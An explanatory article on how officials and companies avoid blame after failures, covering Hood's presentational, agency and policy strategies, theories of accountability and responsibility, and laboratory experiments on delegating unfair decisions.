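# Blame avoidance: how officials and companies weaken accountability after a decision has gone wrong

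## Blame, accountability after the event, and why officials fear blame

Blame avoidance is the effort by people who hold office or run organisations to avoid blame for a bad outcome. Ministers, civil servants, company directors and hospital managers all do it. Some methods involve what they say and when they say it, such as denying a failure, making excuses, apologising or publishing a report late on a Friday. Others involve how an organisation makes decisions. A minister may hand a dangerous choice to an agency, or a board may follow its experts so closely that no member seems to have chosen anything. Political scientists have studied blame avoidance under this name since the 1980s. It matters for accountability because an official who escapes blame may also escape having to explain what went wrong.

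An invented case helps to distinguish the ideas. A ministry of energy can license a gas depot on the edge of a port town. The depot would lower fuel bills across the region, but a leak could kill people. The minister moves the decision to a new licensing agency and instructs it to "balance safety and supply". The agency appoints a committee of nine engineers, who vote seven to two to grant the licence. Four years later the depot burns and eleven people die.

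### The two parts of blame

People blame a particular person or body when they think a bad outcome was avoidable and hold that person or body responsible for it. Both beliefs are necessary. If the townspeople believe that a freak lightning strike destroyed the depot and that no valve or inspection would have helped, they mourn without blaming anyone. They may instead be sure that a cheap valve would have saved eleven lives, but have a grievance without knowing whom to blame because they cannot tell whether the ministry, the agency, the committee or the operator should have insisted on it.

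Harm and responsibility are both perceptions, and the facts constrain them only loosely. A minister who never heard of the valve may lose office over it, while the inspector who skipped a visit keeps their job. So an official under threat can dispute the harm by saying nobody could have foreseen it, or dispute the responsibility by saying the agency made the decision. Blame shifting means moving blame to another party whom people can name. Blame obfuscation means making responsibility so unclear that less blame falls on anyone. Delegation, or handing a task or decision to someone else inside or outside the organisation, can shift blame or obscure it.

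### Accountability as a sequence

Anyone can blame a minister, but accountability is a narrower concept. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

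After the fire, a parliamentary committee summons the head of the licensing agency. She hands over the file and defends the licence. Members question her about the valve and judge her conduct. She may then face consequences, such as dismissal, a fine or a reputation ruined on live television. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, whether or not anyone imposes them, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The forum, here the committee, need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, can often only expose a failure. Parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency.

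Under this definition, accountability applies to decisions already taken. Consulting residents before granting the licence would have been participation, and putting the agency's files online would have been transparency. Both may be valuable, but neither obliges a particular person to answer to a particular body for the decision afterwards. Bovens adds that many officials foresee a forum's verdict and adjust their policies to it. Defenders of accountability count on this foresight, but blame avoidance starts from it too. An official who foresees a hearing can make the depot safer or arrange for somebody else to be questioned.

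Blame avoidance can act at every step of the accountability process. Delegation changes who must explain a decision, so the minister can tell parliament that licences are a matter for the agency. Vague instructions make questioning less effective, since nobody can be shown to have broken an order to "balance safety and supply". When the forum judges the case, the agency head points to the engineers' vote. If a consequence is unavoidable, her resignation may satisfy the public before anyone turns to the minister. Avoidance at an earlier step gives more complete protection, because an official who is never called before a forum doesn't have to defend the decision there.

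A minister who delegates a decision to an agency is not necessarily evading accountability. Accountability passes to the agency along with the decision if the agency can really refuse a licence, has the staff to judge the application, and must defend its choice before parliament. Accountability weakens when the person who controls the decision doesn't have to answer for it, for example if the minister keeps telephoning the agency to hurry the licence along while telling parliament that the agency is independent.

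Someone who escapes accountability in one forum may still face it in another. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social accountability, each with its own standards, and calls the result for public bodies "the problem of many eyes". The engineers might satisfy the parliamentary committee, but a professional tribunal could still take away their right to practise.

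### Why blame weighs more than credit

Officials would have less reason for these precautions if the public rewarded success as strongly as it punishes failure. The usual explanation for this imbalance is negativity bias, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. R. Kent Weaver based the field's founding argument on this bias in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), writing that voters are "more sensitive to real or potential losses than they are to gains". Weaver inferred that politicians act mainly to avoid blame for unpopular actions, and only secondarily to claim credit for popular ones. The article draws on psychology, including Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on how people choose between gains and losses, and on election research, including Howard Bloom and Douglas Price's 1975 study of the unequal effects of recession and prosperity on voters.

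Simple arithmetic shows why negativity bias can lead a minister to delegate. Let *G* be the public's gain from a decision, *L* its loss, and *λ* the extra weight that voters give to losses. The public is better off whenever *G* exceeds *L*, but the minister's standing rises only if *G* exceeds *λL*. Suppose the depot brings gains of 100 and losses of 60, and voters count losses double. The public is 40 better off, but the minister is 20 worse off (100 − 120). If delegating halves both the credit and the blame that reach the minister, it reduces this deficit from 20 to 10, so the minister is better off delegating. Without negativity bias, delegating would cut the minister's political gain from 40 to 20, so the minister would keep the decision.

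That explains the oddest effect Weaver described, which is that politicians give up discretion even when it offers them good chances to claim credit. Linking pensions automatically to inflation is a standard example. Legislators no longer get to announce a rise, but they avoid the annual argument about its size. Other strategies on Weaver's list are keeping an awkward issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, "passing the buck", and abandoning an unpopular position to join the winning side.

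The psychological evidence for the bias is reasonably solid. Guglielmo and Malle, in *Asymmetric morality*, compared moral judgements of bad and good behaviour and found blame both more extreme and more finely graded than praise. They studied moral judgement in general, however, rather than voting. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports a finding by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen that is closer to government. Elected officials who received performance data became readier to hold bureaucrats responsible for results, but only where the data showed poor performance. Moynihan and Nielsen concluded that bureaucrats who understand this will work to avoid low scores rather than to achieve high ones. Because politicians are doing the judging here, the fear of blame extends well below elected office.

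The argument is weaker when it moves from biased voters to politicians motivated "primarily" by blame. It assumes that politicians see the threat, and a minister with a safe seat and a divided opposition may not. It also overlooks that blame often comes from rivals. A later paper from Brookings (2013), the Washington research institute where Weaver worked, describes American politicians as caught in a "blame trap", in which they blame opponents to please supporters and win over undecided voters. Where many actors can block a law, the usual result is stalemate, which makes the public more cynical and the next round of accusations more believable.

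Officials' fear of blame is also not evidence that deflecting it works. In survey experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022), elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because they looked like better leaders. Kuipers and Brändström, in *Accountability and Blame Avoidance After Crises*, judge denial to be the most common response to accusations and the least effective. Officials who deflect blame may misjudge how the public will react. They may also be protecting something a poll would not measure, such as their position in a later lawsuit.

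### Before the event and after it

A minister who sets up an agency to run a hazardous depot can be avoiding blame in advance, which is different from facing the cameras after a fire there. Anticipatory blame avoidance aims to keep a risky matter from becoming a public issue, and to leave the official well placed if it does. It requires information about where the dangers lie and the formal authority to rearrange duties. The drawback is that the agency gets the credit if the depot runs safely for thirty years. Officials therefore have reason to save such arrangements for the matters most likely to turn out badly.

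Reactive blame avoidance begins once the harm is public. Officials may lose their posts, so they have little reason to hold back. Few people would believe a minister who blamed an agency created after the event, so officials mostly try to persuade the public by contesting the facts, ordering an inquiry, apologising or dismissing a subordinate. Debating skill, a good reputation and the party leader's loyalty matter more at this stage than the power to reassign responsibilities. In the terms used by Christopher Hood, the field's leading theorist, officials use agency and policy strategies mostly before the event and presentational strategies mostly after it.

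The two phases are connected. A minister can blame an agency created four years earlier and truthfully say, "I did not take this decision."

### The problem of many hands

Large organisations often spread responsibility among so many people in their ordinary work that nobody needs to hide it. Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. In the depot case, an official drafted the vague instruction, a lawyer approved it, nine engineers voted, an inspector signed a form and a manager at the operating company postponed the repair; two of these people have since retired.

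According to Bovens, a forum has four options when many people contributed to a decision. It can hold the agency as a body to account, which spares it the search for culprits. It can have the minister answer for everyone. It can hold every member answerable for the whole, which seems tolerable for a small cabinet but unjust for a statistician who only processed the figures. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens considers this last option morally the most adequate, but it is also the most laborious because the forum has to reconstruct who did what.

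Thompson also favours personal responsibility and bases it on two tests, one of cause and one of will, which *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out in detail. A person is a cause of an outcome if it would not have happened without that person's act or omission. Applied rigidly, this test implies that no member of the committee was a cause. Seven members voted for the licence when five votes would have been enough, so each of the seven can truthfully say that it would have passed anyway. Thompson rejects the excuse that "someone else would have" done it, because if it excuses one person it excuses each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. Under the corrected test, a person's act is a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Without the two spare votes, each of the remaining five was needed, and the same reasoning applies to any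 of the seven.

A person meets the test of will if they could have acted otherwise. Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that a senior official need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The minister did not know about the valve, but a minister who presses an agency to issue licences faster should expect somebody to skimp on inspections.

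Even so, Thompson concedes that all the individual faults added together may still look small beside the disaster. Thompson therefore proposes making named people responsible for monitoring and correcting an organisation's structure, so that somebody can be held to account next time. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for taking a different approach. Its report said that its aim was not "to assign individual blame". One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission, and that if the report had included a single paragraph against Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, the *New York Times* would have reported nothing else. The commission stayed united and its report became a best seller, but the report did not judge the individuals who had made the key decisions.

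Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that the conclusion that responsibility goes missing "in principle" in joint action is hasty and comes mainly from faulty method. Many cases in which nobody seems responsible for the outcome may turn out to be cases in which several people are responsible for different parts of it, such as an engineer for a vote and a manager for a late repair. But a parliamentary committee with six weeks and an incomplete file may be unable to trace who was responsible for what, and this protects an official trying to avoid blame nearly as well as if nobody were responsible.

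### What the kinds of evidence can prove

Saying that a minister escaped blame by delegating implies that the minister received less blame than they otherwise would have, that delegation was the reason, and that the minister intended that effect. Almost no single study can establish all three.

Experiments are the best way to establish cause. In a laboratory game, researchers choose at random who may delegate an unfair choice, so any difference in how much players punish is an effect of delegation. However, the stakes are small sums of money, and the players are not ministers. Survey experiments randomly vary the wording of a news story and measure how much blame respondents assign. They are closer to real politics, but a respondent usually reads one short text, without a reply from an opposition politician.

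Researchers can study blame in real controversies by classifying who blames whom in newspaper reports. But it is hard to tell from these reports whether delegation reduces blame, because governments do not delegate at random, and an agency may draw little criticism simply because its work is dull. Release dates show when officials published bad news. A regular pattern can suggest that they chose the timing to limit blame, but an innocent timetable might produce the same pattern.

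The best evidence of motive is the memoranda and testimony that inquiries collect. Because inquiries follow scandals, they over-represent cases in which blame avoidance failed. A court ruling establishes whether an arrangement legally protects a company, but not why the company adopted it. Company documents show who is formally answerable for harm, but they are written before any harm occurs, so they don't show who is held to account in practice.

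Anticipatory avoidance is the hardest kind to study because, when it succeeds completely, there is no scandal, coverage or inquiry. Researchers can check whether delegation is more common in fields where the risk of blame is higher, or trace an agency's origins through its founders' papers. Those papers may not reveal the motive either, since a minister could have signed the same bill to have engineers judge gas depots or to have somebody else to blame.

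## The theory: presentational, agency and policy strategies

Most research on blame avoidance starts from Christopher Hood's typology of presentational, agency and policy strategies in *The Blame Game* (2011). Hood, who died in 2025, studied the machinery of government and held chairs in Sydney, London and Oxford.

Blame-avoidance strategies fall into three families, each with four sub-types. Presentational strategies are arguments, apologies, distractions and silences. In an agency strategy, an official places formal responsibility on other people or bodies. In a policy strategy, the official picks a way of working, such as a fixed procedure, that makes it hard to blame any one person. Blame depends on a belief about harm and a belief about responsibility, and the table sorts the sub-types by which of these they try to weaken.

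| Family | Sub-type | Belief it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Presentational | Winning the argument | Harm (denial, justification) or responsibility (excuse) |
| Presentational | Drawing a line | Neither; the official concedes early and hopes for a lighter penalty |
| Presentational | Changing the subject | Harm, by moving attention elsewhere |
| Presentational | Keeping a low profile | Harm, and often responsibility, by withholding facts |
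| Agency | Delegation | Responsibility, which moves to the delegate |
| Agency | Defensive reorganisation | Responsibility, because the trail goes cold |
| Agency | Partnerships | Responsibility, which several bodies now share |
| Agency | Use of the market | Responsibility, which moves to a supplier |
| Policy | Fixed protocols | Responsibility, because the official had no choice |
| Policy | Herding | Responsibility, because nobody stands out |
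| Policy | Making individuals bear the risk | Responsibility, which moves to the person who chose |
| Policy | Not acting | Harm, because an omission is harder to notice than an act |

### Presentational strategies

In *Blame Avoidance in Government Communication*, a linguistics thesis on the British government after the financial crisis, Hansson (2016) describes in detail how officials try to win the argument. They can deny all or part of the problem, and can also attack the accuser. They can make an excuse, which admits the harm but disputes responsibility, or offer a justification, which accepts responsibility but disputes the harm. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, did both in a newspaper article in October 2008, two days after his government announced a bank rescue of up to £500 billion. He justified the rescue as protection for every family and business in Britain, and offered the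 excuse that "nobody could have anticipated the action taken in America".

Drawing a line means accepting blame early, usually with an apology, so that critics have less to demand. President Kennedy publicly took responsibility for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and his approval rating rose to 83 per cent. A foreign crisis often lifts a president's rating anyway, but in survey experiments Miller and Reeves found the same advantage for leaders who accepted blame. However, a superior may treat the apology as a confession and dismiss the person who made it.

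Officials change the subject by raising another issue, or by releasing bad news when public attention is on something else. On 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in a British ministry, emailed colleagues that it was a very good day to get out anything they wanted to bury. Officials keep a low profile by restricting information, staying silent or putting private pressure on the media. After the fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957, Harold Macmillan's government published a shortened account and withheld the full inquiry report, which the public could not read until 1988.

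### Agency strategies

Delegation works by giving the public someone else to blame. In 1988 the US Congress wanted to close surplus military bases, but no member wanted to vote to close one at home. Congress gave the choice to a commission and let itself reject the commission's list only as a whole. Members could then protest the closure of their local base without stopping the closures.

Defensive reorganisation breaks the link between a failure and the people who could answer for it. Britain's Child Support Agency, which collected maintenance from absent parents, opened in 1993 and soon became notorious for errors. The government replaced it with a commission in 2008, then abolished the commission in 2012 and moved its work into a ministry. By then, a parent with a complaint from 1994 was dealing with a third organisation. Ministers may have hoped that each change would improve the service,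 but the changes still made it harder to trace who was responsible for earlier errors.

In a partnership, each party can blame the others. Three companies had shared the work on the well where the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. At a Senate hearing, BP pointed to the safety valve on Transocean's rig, Transocean pointed to the cement that Halliburton had pumped, and Halliburton pointed to BP's instructions.

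Using the market puts a commercial supplier between the official and the public. The security firm G4S could not supply all the guards it had promised for the 2012 London Olympics, and the government sent in 3,500 extra troops. The firm's chief executive had to concede to a parliamentary committee that the affair was a humiliating shambles. Massey, a political scientist who reviewed Hood's book, says such arrangements give senior policymakers "a veneer of deniability" when their own decisions on budgets and training have contributed to a disaster.

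### Policy strategies

Under a fixed protocol, an official can answer any accusation by showing that they followed the rules. Hood describes the result as "turning human functionaries into some approximation of robots". Farrow's *Processes of risk and blame in a police organisation* (2024), based on fieldwork in a British police force, records the saying "If it wasn't written down, then it didn't happen". Farrow argues that many practices that police officers call risk-averse are really forms of blame avoidance. An officer who fills in a form for an unlikely danger may do little to reduce it, but has a defence if it occurs.

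Herding means deciding as a group, or doing what everyone else in the same position does. On 15 March 2021 Germany, France, Italy and Spain all suspended the AstraZeneca Covid vaccine over reports of blood clots. A government that kept using it when the others stopped would have faced the blame for any later deaths alone. The head of Italy's medicines agency called his country's suspension political and said it had followed the decisions of other European countries.

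Officials can also leave the choice, and so the risk, to the individual. In 2014 the British government announced that people would be able to withdraw their private pension savings as they liked. Steve Webb, the pensions minister, said that if someone bought a Lamborghini and ended up living on the state pension, that was their choice.

An organisation can also avoid blame by doing nothing, because few people notice when a study is not commissioned. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control, the US public health agency, from spending its injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. The law did not prohibit research on gun injuries, but the agency largely stopped funding it for about twenty years.

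Staff at different levels can use different strategies. Boerbaitz's review of *The Blame Game* lists Hood's groups as the people at the top, those who deal with the public, everyone in between, and the world outside government. A chief executive can delegate downwards, while a constable can only keep to the protocol, so protecting one person often exposes another to blame. Farrow found that managers called officers risk-averse and so left them with the burden of managing risk, while officers said that a risk-averse organisation had left them no choice.

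### Expert committees, group votes and vague instructions

Where an expert committee fits in this scheme depends on how the official uses it. If the committee takes the decision itself, the official has delegated. If the official promises always to follow its advice, the arrangement is closer to a protocol. An official who sits and votes with the members is herding. *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) gives the example of officials who use expert commissions to back up their decisions on early parole for potentially dangerous criminals, but remain politically responsible for those decisions.

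Such officials can still formally refuse the commission's advice, but doing so is risky. If they overrule the experts and the prisoner reoffends, they take all the blame, which they would have shared with the commission had they followed its advice. In practice, the commission therefore makes the decision, but parliament can question only the officials.

Group decisions are a kind of herding, and they give members only limited protection. People can still blame the committee as a whole, and Hansson notes that herding may only make the blame less targeted. Group decisions protect members best when the committee keeps no record of who argued for what.

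Deliberate vagueness can serve any of the three kinds of strategy. In a public statement, it makes the harm hard to pin down. In an agency's mandate, it helps the minister deflect blame, because the agency has to choose between aims the minister left in conflict and so appears responsible for the choice. Protocols can also be vague. Hansson analysed the British Cabinet Office's guidance for press officers who receive an improper request from a minister. The guidance reads like a rulebook, but it advises that "it is right to explore whether a compromise can be reached", so a press officer can cite it whatever they decide. Hansson accepts that some vagueness is necessary because nobody can foresee every case, so a vague instruction alone is weak evidence of blame avoidance.

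### Weaver's list and the two-stage model

Most of Weaver's eight strategies of 1986 fit easily into Hood's families. Keeping an issue off the agenda and redefining it are presentational. Passing the buck and finding a scapegoat are agency strategies, although politicians often choose the scapegoat only after the failure. Jumping on the bandwagon and "circling the wagons", in which politicians spread the blame by acting together, are both herding. Under "stop me before I kill again", politicians bind themselves in advance so that they cannot make a popular mistake, much as a protocol would bind them. Throwing good money after bad, or spending to delay a reckoning, has no obvious place in Hood's scheme.

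Hood's main addition is to extend the argument beyond politicians, who fear voters, to civil servants, hospital managers and constables, who fear superiors, inspectors and courts more than elections.

Hinterleitner and Sager instead sort the strategies by how they affect two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the probability that a risky matter becomes a public scandal. The second, *q*, is the probability that the official suffers for it if it does. The official's overall danger is *p* × *q*. In this model, policy strategies mainly lower *p*. Agency strategies make it easier to lower *q* later, and presentational strategies lower *q* once the scandal has begun. If a minister faces *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, the danger is 0.10, and halving either number cuts it to 0.05.

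The two methods are worth the same to the minister but are very different for the people living beside a gas depot, because a lower *q* does not make a fire any less likely. A lower *p* may mean that the depot leaks less, or that fewer people hear about the leaks. The model also separates the families of strategies too neatly, since a protocol lowers *q* as well when the official can say afterwards that they followed it.

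The model is more useful for predicting when tactics matter. Hinterleitner and Sager expect officials to have little room for manoeuvre where the loss is severe and responsibility is clear. Responsibility is less clear in federal countries such as Germany, where several levels of government share the work, and in projects that involve many public and private bodies. An official's skill and preparation should matter more there.

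### Why legislators delegate to regulators

Morris Fiorina, an American political scientist, explained the creation of regulatory agencies in similar terms in *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms* (1982). A legislature that wants to regulate an industry can write detailed rules and leave the courts to enforce them, or it can pass a general mandate and let an agency write the rules. Voters can see who imposed the costs when the legislature writes detailed rules, but under a general mandate the agency announces the costs later and legislators can disguise their part in them.

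In the previous section's depot example, delegation halved credit and blame alike, leaving the minister with a smaller loss. Fiorina's argument is stronger if delegation removes more blame than credit. The depot brings gains of 100, and voters weigh its losses as 120. A minister who keeps 80 per cent of the credit and 40 per cent of the blame gains 32 (80 − 48) but would lose 20 by deciding in person.

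Such an imbalance is plausible because a legislator can take credit on the day a clean-air law passes, years before an inspector fines a local factory. Fiorina had already described a further benefit in a 1977 book on Congress. When constituents have trouble with the agency, their representative can intervene and earn gratitude for solving a problem that Congress helped create.

The blame explanation for delegation depends on voters losing track of who gave the agency its powers. Legislators also have other reasons to delegate. They lack the time and knowledge to set limits for hundreds of chemicals, and may want to put a policy beyond the reach of their successors. Fiorina recognised in later work that delegation also carries a risk, because the agency may not do what the legislators want. Unlike the other explanations, the blame explanation predicts that legislators will delegate unpopular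 choices and keep popular ones, even where both are equally technical.

### Where the strategies fail

Delegated blame can return to the person who delegated it. Hood treats this problem, known as blame reversion, as a central weakness of agency strategies. It usually happens because politicians want to avoid blame but keep control. A minister who telephones the agency every week leaves evidence of who was in charge, as the dispute over the dismissal of the head of the English prison service in 1995 showed. Blame can also return because the delegate fights back. A scapegoat who has a good lawyer and has kept all the emails may do more damage than the original failure. Hansson points out that opponents can also treat the attempt to blame a subordinate as a new offence.

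Some strategies undercut one another. A minister who gives an agency a detailed protocol can show that the risk was under control, but then has more trouble claiming that the agency made the choices. An apology does little to reduce blame if it follows a week of denials. Herding makes it hard to find a convincing scapegoat, since a committee that insisted on acting as one cannot easily claim that a single member was responsible.

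Hood (2007), in *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?*, argues that transparency measures may have no effect when officials are determined to avoid blame. How officials respond also depends on the form of scrutiny. A police officer who expects a disciplinary hearing writes everything down, while a minister's adviser who expects a freedom of information request has reason to telephone instead of writing.

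These strategies harm the public even when they succeed. In Massey's summary, Hood complains that the handling of risk is "often inflexible and unintelligent". Farrow cites the Flanagan Report, a 2008 review of British policing, which found that a "just in case" mentality led forces to design procedures around the worst imaginable outcome. Officers who are busy documenting unlikely dangers have less time to deal with likely ones. The organisation also learns less, because staff who are protecting themselves give unreliable accounts of their own mistakes.

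### Can blame avoidance do good?

Hood rejects the view that blame games are pure waste, but reviewers and publishers have conflated several claims about their benefits. According to the publisher's summary of *The Blame Game*, blaming can help "to pin down responsibility". This defends the accusers but is of little help in assessing the people trying to escape them. Massey adds that fear of blame keeps public servants to the rules on safety and corruption. This is plausible, but it defends the threat of blame, and the argument would be strongest if nobody could avoid blame.

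The claim about avoidance rests on a test that Hansson quotes from Hood. A presentational strategy is good to the extent that it draws citizens into serious argument about policy and "clarifies where fault lies". Hood uses this test to judge winning the argument broadly positive, and changing the subject and keeping a low profile negative. Officials who argue back have to give reasons, which opponents can examine. Brown's article passes the test reasonably well. David Cameron, then leader of the opposition, had argued in 2007 that Labour had let Britain build up dangerous debts. Brown blamed a shock from abroad that no single government could control. A reader of both would at least know that the dispute was about what a British government could have prevented.

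A case from January 2012 fits Hood's classification less well. *The Times* reported, using the public auditor's figures, that government departments had wasted more than £31 billion in two years. Francis Maude, the responsible minister, replied that the government had saved £3.75 billion in ten months, enough to fund 200,000 nurses. Because Maude was trying to win the argument, his reply counts as broadly positive in Hood's classification. But as Hansson shows, Maude never addressed the £31 billion. The reply fails Hood's own test because readers learned nothing from it about where fault lay, so the quality of an answer matters more than its sub-type.

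Agency strategies are easier to defend than this might suggest. Boerbaitz describes a director who responds to a failure by handing some powers to an advisory board, and reports Hood's view that the choice between deflecting blame and improving the organisation can be a false one. Boerbaitz objects that Hood therefore has trouble proving that blame avoidance occurred at all, since motives are hard to establish. That is a serious problem for a theory of why officials act. It matters less for accountability, which survives if the board has real power and must answer for using it, whatever the director's motive. In that case, a director acting in self-protection has still made it clearer who is responsible. Fixed protocols can do the same when they require a named person to sign each step. Herding and partnerships usually make responsibility less clear, and Hood's argument gives little reason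 to defend them.

### Predictions that evidence can check

Hood's blame typology cannot itself be true or false, but the mechanisms behind it lead to predictions, some of which could turn out to be wrong. Hood knew that typologies have this limit. Page and McLean recall that in an earlier book on the tools of government he asked whether sorting them was any more useful than "collecting stamps".

If delegation shifts blame, people should blame the decision-maker less and the delegate more when the delegate takes the final step, even if the outcome is the same. If delegation instead obscures who is responsible, total blame should fall. Blame reversion implies that delegation offers less protection when people can see that the decision-maker kept control or chose a delegate who was bound to act badly.

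After ministers hand a service to an agency, the press should blame them less for similar failures than it did before, though the effect should be weaker where the harm is severe and the minister closely involved. If officials retreat in stages, they should first deny a problem, then admit it but disclaim responsibility, and finally accept responsibility. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) tested this sequence on the British school exam failures of 2000 and 2002. If officials bury bad news, damaging reports should cluster on days when the public is distracted, and should do so more than harmless reports from the same office.

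Hinterleitner and Sager propose comparing policy fields to test whether officials choose certain arrangements to avoid blame. If they do, independent regulators, automatic formulas and tangled partnerships should be more common where the risk of blame is high. An earlier study suggests that the pattern will be untidy. In *Risk regulation under pressure*, Hood and Rothstein (2001) examined how six British systems of risk regulation responded to demands for openness. Only three had come under substantial pressure, and the organisations in those three responded in varied ways. Hood and Rothstein explain this variation partly by efforts to prevent blame in stages and partly by organisations' tendency to carry on according to their own logic.

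## Laboratory experiments on delegating an unfair decision

Economists study delegation in the laboratory by comparing how heavily victims punish players who make an unfair choice themselves with how heavily they punish players who delegate it. Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) ran with students in Zurich and reported in *Shifting the Blame*.

### The four-player game

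Four anonymous players share 20 points. The first player can choose a fair split, which gives everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gives the first and second players 9 points each and the other two, the receivers, 1 point each. The first player can also delegate the choice to the second, who must then pick one of the two splits. Because both earn more from the unfair split and the delegate has no special skill or information, the design removes the usual good reasons for delegating and leaves the wish to avoid punishment as a motive.

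After the split, one receiver, drawn at random, could pay 1 point to take up to 7 points from the other players, divided in any way. A receiver left with 1 point by an unfair split had to spend all of it to punish anyone. Receivers wrote down their punishments for every possible situation before they knew what had happened. This gave the researchers data even on situations that rarely came up, although people may punish differently when they are actually angry.

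Each point was worth 3 Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time. Bartling and Fischbacher ran the game with and without delegation and with and without punishment, and each student took part in only one version. The main version, which allowed both, had 144 participants in 36 groups.

### Who lost points

When first players chose the unfair split themselves, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from them. When first players delegated and the delegate chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the delegate. The table also gives results for a version in which the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, and another in which students played the main game ten times.

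| Version | Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main game | First player | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| Main game | Delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| Die | First player | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| Die | Die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |
| Ten rounds | First player | 3.43 | 0.50 | 3.93 |
| Ten rounds | Delegate | 0.86 | 3.09 | 3.95 |

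The totals help distinguish blame shifting from blame obfuscation. In the main game, receivers took about as many points from the pair after delegation as they did when the first player chose directly. Delegation therefore shifted blame to the delegate without reducing the total much, as one would expect when everybody can see who made the choice. When the die chose, the total fell by about a quarter. Receivers could not punish a die, and they put only part of the blame back on the person who had rolled it.

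Delegation gave only partial protection. When the delegate was unfair, delegators lost 1.31 points, compared with 0.75 for second players who had stood by while the first player was unfair, presumably because a delegator had passed up the chance to guarantee a fair split. When the delegate was fair, the delegator lost only 0.24 points, about the same as someone who had chosen the fair split in person. Two first players could therefore both delegate, and one would lose over five times as much as the other because of the delegate's choice, although a parliamentary committee that asked whether it was right to delegate would have to treat them alike.

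The threat of punishment by receivers also raised the share of first players who delegated from 17 to 56 per cent. Since nothing else differed between the two versions, this is unusually clear evidence that first players delegated to avoid punishment. It is harder to explain why 17 per cent delegated without that threat, because delegating could not increase their payoff and would reduce it if the delegate chose fairly. Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that some people want the larger payoff without thinking of themselves as greedy.

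Delegating also gave first players a higher expected payoff. Of the 20 delegates in the main game, 8 chose the unfair split, so a first player who delegated could expect 0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24), or 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 from choosing the fair split directly and 4.73 from choosing the unfair one. However, the option to delegate did not leave receivers worse off. With punishment possible, 38 per cent of groups ended up with the unfair split when delegation was ruled out, and 39 per cent when it was allowed.

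Bartling and Fischbacher looked for conditions under which receivers would recognise delegation as a way to avoid blame. In one version, the first player could only choose the fair split or delegate, so a first player who wanted 9 points had to delegate. After an unfair result, delegators lost 1.53 points, up from 1.31, but the difference could be due to chance. Delegates lost less than before, 2.85 points instead of 3.96.

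Experience did not help the receivers either. They punished in the same pattern over all ten rounds, while the share of first players who delegated rose from 53 per cent in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. But the groups changed at random after every round, so receivers could not learn that a particular player always delegated, as voters can with a minister.

### A measure of responsibility

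Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula for how much of the blame each player should attract. It measures how much each player's move raises the probability of the bad outcome, starting from the probability before anyone has moved, and divides the blame among the players in proportion to those increases. No share is assigned to chance. A player who lowers the probability gets a share of zero, and so does everyone if the bad outcome never happens.

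Let *a* be the proportion of first players who choose the unfair split themselves, *d* the proportion who delegate, and *b* the proportion of delegates who choose the unfair split. The probability of an unfair outcome at the start is *a* + *db*. Delegating changes it to *b*, and a delegate who then chooses the unfair split raises it to 1. As long as delegating raises the probability, the delegator's share is

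(*b* − *a* − *db*) / (1 − *a* − *db*).

In the main game, 6 of 36 first players chose the unfair split and 20 delegated the choice. Of the 20 delegates, 8 chose the unfair split. The starting probability of an unfair split was therefore 6/36 + 8/36, or 38.9 per cent. Delegating raised it by 1.1 percentage points to 40 per cent, and the delegate's choice of the unfair split raised it by another 60 points to 100 per cent. The delegator's share of the total increase is 1.1 / 61.1, or about 2 per cent. The receivers were harsher on the delegator than this share implies. They took 5.27 points from the two players, including 1.31, or about a quarter, from the delegator.

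The formula should use the punishers' beliefs about other players. The observed rates are only a substitute for those beliefs, because the receivers did not know the rates. Bartling and Fischbacher therefore paid 32 other students to guess the rates as accurately as possible and calculated the delegator's share from each student's guesses. The average share was again 2 per cent. Most of the students thought delegates were about as likely to be unfair as first players who decided for themselves, and if so, delegating hardly changes the risk of an unfair outcome.

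Other beliefs would give very different results. If a receiver correctly predicts the first players' behaviour but expects 80 per cent of delegates to be unfair, the starting probability is 61 per cent, delegating raises it to 80, and the delegator's share is nearly half. This makes precise one of the predictions about blame reversion, that delegation protects the delegator less when the delegate was bound to act badly.

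Although the formula was wrong about delegators, it predicted punishment better than its rivals. It accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in the points that receivers took away. A measure based on dislike of unequal outcomes accounted for only 21 per cent, because it cannot explain why receivers cared who had made the choice. A measure based on the unkindness of each player's intentions accounted for 29 per cent, but it cannot explain why a delegator's punishment depended on what the delegate did afterwards. The product of these two measures accounted for 37 per cent.

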